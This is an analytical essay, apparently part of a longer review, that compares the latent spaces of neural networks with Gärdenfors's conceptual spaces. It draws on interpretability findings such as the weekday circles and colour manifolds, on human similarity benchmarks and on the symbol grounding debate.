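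The separation into domains was to be expected, since the network was given labels specifying each word's domain. The order within a domain is more interesting because the labels did not specify it. With a larger set of colours, the model arranged them as blue, indigo, violet, red, orange, yellow and green, which follows the hue circle. Different training runs put different colours at the two ends, as we would expect if a network has to lay a circle out on a line and can cut it anywhere. But the cut puts two neighbouring hues at opposite ends, so the model gets the similarity between them badly wrong.

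Shape has a similar problem. The model put the circle between the triangle and the square, but on a line one of three shapes has to fall between the other two, whether or not it really belongs there. Shaikh and colleagues later trained the model with only one label per image, and accuracy stayed at 92% or above, though each label still came with its domain.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

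Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's vectors represent, usually avoid choosing the qualities in advance. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite each vector *x* as a sum

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₘdₘ*

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *z* measures how active that feature is. The activities cannot be negative, and training pushes most of them to zero. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 32,000 features for DINOv2, a vision model from Meta. About eight of them were active for each patch of an image. Researchers then give a feature a meaning by looking at what activates it.

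Like a quality dimension, a feature is a direction with degrees, and the autoencoder finds it without human ratings. But a feature is inactive for most inputs, whereas a quality dimension such as weight applies to every stone. Many features also correspond to a single value, such as Wednesday, rather than to a whole dimension, such as day of the week. However, Fel and colleagues found pairs of features that point in opposite directions and form the two poles of one axis. Such a pair is closer to Gärdenfors's idea of a dimension than either feature alone.

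Some structures need more than one axis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped autoencoder features by cosine similarity, rebuilt the network's vectors from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and others did the same for months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. If Monday is day 0, day *k* lies near the point

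( cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7) )

and its angle identifies the day. No single direction could do this, because on a line Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. A linear probe for one direction would miss the structure that makes this dimension resemble hue.

The circles also affect what some models write. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They then moved the vector for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. This is better evidence that the models use the circle than a successful probe, which shows only that the information is available. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems.

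### Whether the circle has anything between the days

The hue circle is continuous, since every point between red and yellow is a colour. Engels and colleagues found signs that the weekday circle is also continuous. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" shifted the vector towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shifts but interpret them differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

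The researchers also moved the vector around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer. The model's output stayed much the same near each day and changed quickly in between. In ordinary web text, the vectors formed seven clusters once the researchers subtracted the effect of the surrounding words. The names of the weekdays explain part of the step pattern in the output, and it is not certain that a region where the output barely changes always marks a real state of the model. Still, the different tests all indicate that the arcs between the days are largely empty.

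Gärdenfors allows discrete dimensions, so seven days on a circle could still form a dimension. But convexity is a weak constraint on such a dimension, since there is hardly anything between neighbouring points. The model's separate representation of day and hour may be more useful for his theory. The main direction for clock time was at 88 degrees to the plane of the weekday circle, so the two can vary almost independently.

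### What would count as a domain

Engels and colleagues test for something that sounds like Gärdenfors's distinction between integral and separable dimensions. They call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into either two statistically independent parts or parts that are never active together, and reducible otherwise.

However, the two distinctions do not always coincide. Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of a feature that might be separable in their sense, because one may carry little information about the other. For Gärdenfors they would be integral, since a place cannot have a latitude without a longitude. Conversely, the weight and size of objects are correlated, but they are separable for Gärdenfors because one can state a parcel's weight without its size. A statistical test on vectors therefore cannot establish a domain on its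 own, since its result depends partly on which combinations occur in the data.

Fel and colleagues come closer to Gärdenfors's picture and cite him as a motivation. They propose that each vector in DINOv2 is a sum of mixtures, one from each of a few groups of reference points that they call archetypes. An image patch might be mostly rabbit among animals, mostly brown among colours and mostly fluffy among textures. Within a group, the proportions are positive and add up to one, so each mixture lies inside a convex shape with the archetypes at its corners.

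Part of the argument rests on attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the input. Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors, which always lies inside the convex shape those vectors span. The network then adds the outputs of several heads. This reasoning covers only attention, and other parts of each layer can distort the result.

Fel and colleagues' account matches Gärdenfors's theory only loosely. They treat archetypes as his prototypes and describe prototypes as "often extreme" points, but in his theory a prototype is typically the mean of the known examples and lies well inside its region. They also equate each group with a concept, but a group that contains all the colours would be more like a domain, with brown as a region inside it.

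They describe their experimental results as compatible with their proposal, not as proof of it. Ten archetypes per image reconstructed its patches more accurately than the sparse autoencoder did, and the archetypes tended to become active in clusters. Straight lines between patches quickly left the area where real vectors lie, while routes through neighbouring patches stayed close to it. This last result is hard to reconcile with the proposal, because a sum of convex shapes is itself convex and should contain every straight line between its points. The result fits only if the patches draw on different groups, or if real images leave much of the shape empty.

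Fel and colleagues also prove that the vectors alone do not determine the groups. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles, one pointing up and one pointing down, but also the sum of three line segments. The same set of points could come from two domains with three archetypes each or from three domains with two each. Fel and colleagues suggest looking at attention weights and earlier layers to find out which groups the network combines.

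### Colour as the nearest case

Colour is the best candidate for a domain so far. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, put different colours into the same sentence template and examined the vectors in Llama-3.1-8B. The colours lay on a curved, bowl-like surface, with hue running around it in a circle and lightness as a second dimension. Moving the vector from one colour towards another changed the model's output smoothly, for instance when it had to name the colour for a numerical code. Nobody had trained the model to arrange colours this way. But the template made colour almost the only thing that varied, so the experiment does not show how separate colour is from other properties.

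Individual autoencoder features did not correspond to hue or lightness. In general, each covered only a patch of a surface like this one, and recovering the shape took a group of features. On a similar curve for years, some features responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, and others responded to the decade. Anyone who inspected the features one by one would therefore miss the dimension and see only a list of values.

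Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked for features that are active together or that exclude one another. This separated the features for colours, days and temperature better than cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used. The method also found, without labels, separate groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

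There is some reason to call these groups domains, since no one specified them in advance. But we lack evidence that hue and lightness are integral for the model, or that the model can change an object's colour without changing its shape and weight. Features could also form a group because texts about colour mention many colours. Gupta and colleagues, who found the gaps between weekdays, leave the question of whether the points between colours are meaningful to future work.

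Separate domains may share a layout. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) reports that language models arrange descriptions of water, from icy to boiling, in parallel with temperatures in degrees, even though the two sets are far apart. The same holds for arguments and warfare, and for importance and size. A method based only on similar directions could easily merge importance with size, which a conceptual space would have to keep separate.

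Abstract concepts are also the ones whose dimensions Gärdenfors knew least about. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well the geometry of language models reflects the attributes of different concepts, and got better results for animals, plants and food than for events and cognition. Moving from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to a 70-billion-parameter one improved the results only modestly for the physical concepts and much more for the abstract ones.

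## Whether the distances match human similarity and the space is grounded

Checking whether the distances in a latent space match human judgements of similarity requires collecting those judgements, which takes a lot of work.

### Human judgements as a yardstick

Psychologists usually ask people how similar pairs of items are and then apply multidimensional scaling. This procedure looks for positions *x*₁, *x*₂, … in a space of few dimensions that minimise a quantity such as

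∑ ( ‖*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*‖ − *δᵢⱼ* )²

where *δᵢⱼ* is the dissimilarity people report between items *i* and *j*, and the sum runs over all pairs. A hundred items make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. The finished space also has no position for an item that nobody judged.

In *Cheaper Spaces*, Moullec and Douven (2024) propose taking the distances from ready-made semantic vector spaces instead. They conclude that some of these spaces can approximate human similarity judgements quickly and cheaply. Identifying those spaces still requires comparing them with human judgements, so the saving comes from checking a space on a few items and then using it for many more. They consider it fairly easy to then turn such a space into a conceptual space, by using prototypes to divide it into regions.

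Researchers can also ask models to judge similarity, as psychologists ask people. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had models that process both images and text judge the similarity of pairs of natural objects, then applied multidimensional scaling to the answers. The axes of the resulting spaces corresponded closely to the principal axes of the human space, the directions in which its points vary most. Because these spaces come from the models' answers, they show that the models can reproduce human similarity judgments, but not that distances in any particular layer match those judgments.

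The vectors of many language models lie in a narrow cone, a problem called anisotropy, which makes cosine similarities misleading. A large component shared by all the vectors is enough to cause this. In the fruit example, the prototypes of A and B, at (2, 8) and (8, 5), have a cosine similarity of 0.72. Adding 100 to every coordinate leaves the distance between them unchanged but raises their cosine similarity to 0.999. Subtracting the average vector from every vector removes the shared component.

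Human similarity judgments may not fit the space either. If people judged a hybrid fruit to be exactly halfway between each pair of its three parents, no Euclidean space of any dimension could represent their judgments, because no point is halfway between all three pairs. *The limited place in cognitive space* (2025) describes an experiment with items whose similarities were predicted to have this kind of problem, in which a spatial model distorted the similarities people perceived. This is a problem for Gärdenfors as well as for anyone comparing networks with people. He could reply that the salience weights change from one pair to the next, but then no single set of distances describes human similarity.

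### Distances in language models

*Conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans*, a forum post, discusses a 2023 study by Suresh and colleagues of how people and language models organise two groups of things (tools, and reptiles or amphibians). The structure measured in people was much the same whichever task the researchers used, while the structure measured in a model depended much more on the task. Gärdenfors expects some variation, because attention stretches or shrinks dimensions, but he expects the dimensions themselves to stay the same.

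A later paper, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Ningyu Xu, Qi Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found a more stable layout. The researchers used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which learned only from text. They gave it descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite", each preceded by examples of other descriptions with the right words, and recorded the vector from which it predicted the word, in this case "moon". With 24 examples, the model gave the right word 89% of the time.

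To measure stability, they calculated the similarity of every pair of concepts and compared the results with those from a prompt with 120 examples. The correlation was 0.80 when the prompt contained one example and 0.97 when it contained 24. With enough examples, the layout therefore hardly depends on which ones come first. But all these prompts used the same task, whereas Suresh and colleagues had varied it.

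The table compares the model's vectors with two older kinds of embedding, one with a fixed vector for each word and one with a fixed vector for each sense of a word.

| Test | Word vectors (FastText) | Sense vectors (DeConf) | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings of similarity | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Agreement with people on the odd one out of three | 43% | 50% | 52% |
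| Correct category, using prototypes | 78% | 85% | 91% |

The largest improvement was on the ratings, which came from a test that separates similarity from association. Coffee and cups, for instance, are associated but not similar. Older embeddings tend to confuse the two because similar words and associated words both appear in the same kinds of text.

On the odd-one-out test, the text-only model Llama 3 scored a little more than halfway between chance and the researchers' ceiling of 68%. People had made their choices from pictures, but Llama 3 still did better than the last layers of the pretrained image networks that Dorszewski and colleagues tested, so training on images evidently doesn't guarantee human-like distances.

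The category result fits Gärdenfors's account of prototypes, but a method that compared each item with stored examples worked about as well, so the result does not favour his account over its main rival. The vectors also predicted human ratings on 52 scales, such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82.

The model differed most from people when people had chosen by colour or texture. Brain scans gave a similar result. The model's vectors helped predict activity across much of the visual system while people looked at pictures, but in the early visual areas, an embedding built from human similarity judgements explained activity that the vectors did not.

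### Colour and direction from text alone

Colour is therefore a useful test of how much perceptual structure a model can learn from text. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared the vectors of colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate the differences people see. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) describes the results as generally positive, except for words with several senses, such as "orange" and "violet".

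Pavlick considers these exceptions natural because a word's meaning should reflect everything people use it for. They are more of a problem for a conceptual space, where the colour orange belongs in the colour domain and the fruit also has a taste and a weight. The later study that found a bowl-shaped colour surface in Llama avoided the problem by putting every colour word into the same sentence.

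A text-only model might have the right relations between colours without any connection to the colours themselves. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested how easily one could add that connection. They represented colours as numerical codes and directions as positions in a small grid, gave the models some examples labelled with the right words, and asked them to label new cases. Pavlick compares this to someone lost in the woods who learns which way north and east are and can then work out south and west.

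The largest models performed well above chance, but far from perfectly. They could also generalise to distant parts of the space. For example, a model given examples of the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red could name navy. The models might have memorised some of the answers, because colour codes and names appear together on many web pages. Patel and Pavlick therefore included a control with rotated worlds, which break the memorised pairs but preserve the relations between the concepts.

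A few examples could be enough because, if two layouts in *n* dimensions have the same distances between their points, *n* + 1 well-placed points determine how to rotate, reflect and shift one layout onto the other. A flat map needs three landmarks, and a three-dimensional colour space needs four colours. If the distances are only approximately equal, more examples are needed and errors remain.

Pavlick also cites experiments that connected image networks to a text-only language model through a single linear transformation. The language model wrote fairly detailed captions when the image network had also been trained on language. When the image network had been trained without language, the captions were right only in broad terms, and one described a tennis racket as a baseball bat. These results support a rough correspondence between the two spaces, but that correspondence leaves out the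 fine distinctions a conceptual space should represent.

### The senses and the body

Text alone seems less informative about the other senses and about movement. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Qihui Xu, Yingying Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini models from 2022 and 2023. Seven scales covered properties such as pleasantness, size and concreteness. Six measured how much people experience something through each sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of different parts of the body.

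The researchers counted the cases in which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Each case was one model on one scale.

| Kind of scale | Cases at the human level |
|---|---|
| Not directly about senses or movement | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six cases in the last two rows. It had learned from images as well as text, and its advantage over the text-only GPT-3.5 was greatest on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM. The newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, but a general improvement would not obviously favour the scales related to vision.

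Qihui Xu and colleagues also treated each word's ratings as coordinates, so that "pasta" became a point in a six-dimensional space of the senses, and compared the models' distances between words with people's. Agreement was again highest for the scales unrelated to the senses or movement. It was lowest for movement in the two OpenAI models, and about equally low for the senses and movement in Google's models.

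However, these coordinates are not quality dimensions. The smell scale records how strongly people experience something by smelling it, not what it smells like, so a rose and a rotten egg could have the same rating. A model's latent space could also contain more information than its ratings reveal. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues substantially improved such ratings by fine-tuning models on some of the human data. As with the taste dimensions, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from information already in the model.

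Research on people born blind does not settle how much vision matters for concepts. Ningyu Xu and colleagues cite evidence that blind and sighted people's knowledge of colour differs markedly, while Qihui Xu and colleagues cite studies in which the two groups represent colour concepts similarly. It is also unclear whether every sense matters equally. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) suggest in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* testing whether models that learn from sounds or smells predict human concepts better than models with only text and images.

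### What connects a space to the world

Even if the distances in a latent space match human similarity judgments, the space may not represent anything in the world. Cracks in a wall that happened to match a map of the Paris metro would not represent the metro. A system may also have a space that does represent the world without using it as a thinker uses concepts, just as a thermometer's reading represents temperature although the thermometer does not think about temperature.

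The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this issue in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up word after word without learning what any of them refers to. In his view, people escape this circle because they have learned some words by seeing and handling the things those words name, and can learn further words from definitions. *Language writ large* (Harnad, 2025) argues that ChatGPT does not understand because it lacks this direct sensorimotor grounding, and that its use of language depends on the grounding of the people who wrote its training text. Harnad therefore considers a test of conversation alone insufficient, and describes a stricter test in which a robot has to match people in what it can do as well as in what it can say.

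Pavlick offers two replies. The first draws on conceptual role semantics, which holds that a symbol gets its meaning mostly or entirely from its relations to other symbols and its role in reasoning. If so, a model with the right relations might need no further connection to the world. The second accepts that words must refer to things but denies that each user must have encountered those things. Readers who have never met Pavlick's grandmother, Jean Pavlick, can still refer to her, because a chain of people connects the name to someone who has. A model that learns from human writing could be part of the same chain.

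The second reply is convincing only if a model takes part in the practice of passing on names, rather than just copying its results. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if their producer has certain intentions, which language models plausibly lack. They reject the idea that relying on other speakers could replace those intentions. Pavlick answers a related argument by pointing out that symbols can also have meaning in private calculation, where nobody intends to communicate.

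Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that much of the dispute comes from using one word for five things:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, such as "dog" to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations from the senses or from movement, such as an image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet".
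- Communicative grounding is the process by which two speakers make sure they mean the same thing.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of facts.

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other four kinds, including Harnad's own solution, connect representations to other representations. A camera gives a robot more vectors, but something still has to make those vectors refer to the objects in front of it. For the same reason, training a language model on images does not automatically ground it.

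On their account, an internal state must meet three conditions to refer to something. It must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. The system must use the state because it carries that information. And the state must have a history that gives it the function of carrying the information, since otherwise it could never be wrong. A smoke detector that goes off because of burnt toast has made an error only because people installed it to detect fires.

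Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can acquire such functions without a body. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people prefer. If people prefer true answers, this training favours internal states that track facts about the world. They think that text prediction alone may do the same in limited domains. But preference training will favour states that track plausibility if people prefer answers that merely sound true.

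On this account, a latent space could be about the world even if its distances were wrong. The account also requires much less than understanding, which Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly leave aside.

### Gärdenfors on what AI lacks

Gärdenfors has written more about AI in general than about embeddings. In *Why AI won't take over the world* (2024), a book review, he writes that language models find complex patterns in sequences of words but do not understand the words or have intentions behind what they write. He adds that AI systems cannot handle cases outside the domain of their training. *AI lacks common sense*, a Lund University article about his Swedish book *Kan AI tänka?* (Can AI Think?, 2024), reports his view that even a two-year-old is better than AI at causal thinking. Young children learn the effects of actions by falling, throwing things and building with blocks, and they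 can tell a wave from an attempt to swat a fly.

The university's article answers the question in the book's title with "no, at least not in the way humans think". According to Bergström's (2025) review of the book in a Swedish philosophy journal, Gärdenfors says the question has no definite answer because it depends on what "think" means. He also sees no decisive argument either that AI could reach general human abilities or that it could not.

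A later result contradicts his claim about new situations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 2026 model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar games. The games come without instructions, so players have to explore and infer the goal. They require only very basic prior knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

The games also involve causal thinking, because a player has to learn what each action does. But they are abstract and turn-based, so they do not test the knowledge of falling and stacking that Gärdenfors has in mind.

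Robots provide a closer test. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. In its own work with robots, the AI company Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot.

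A language model can therefore direct a robot's body to some extent, which weakens the claim that AI is confined to text. But Gärdenfors's point about embodiment concerns how children first acquire concepts, and these models had learned theirs before they controlled a robot. The results also aren't evidence for or against his claims about intention, feeling and understanding, since a system could succeed at all these tasks whether or not it has them.

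They also do not show whether a model reasons with a conceptual space. CEU's *Reasoning with concepts* (2026) announced a lecture in which Gärdenfors applied his theory to expectations, induction, analogies and general statements such as "birds fly". To show that a network reasons in this way, researchers would have to change distances or positions in its latent space and find that its conclusions change accordingly. In a small experiment of this kind, researchers moved the representation of a weekday around its circle in Mistral and Llama.

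There is only indirect evidence that models use the vectors that matched human similarity so well. Ningyu Xu and colleagues found that models whose vectors were arranged more like Llama 3's also did better on tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. But more capable models could do better on both measures for other reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that models do not necessarily draw on these representations when they write ordinary text. In the unfamiliar games, ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra writing down the mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. In Gärdenfors's terms, those rules belong to the symbolic level, whatever geometry the model used to arrive at them.
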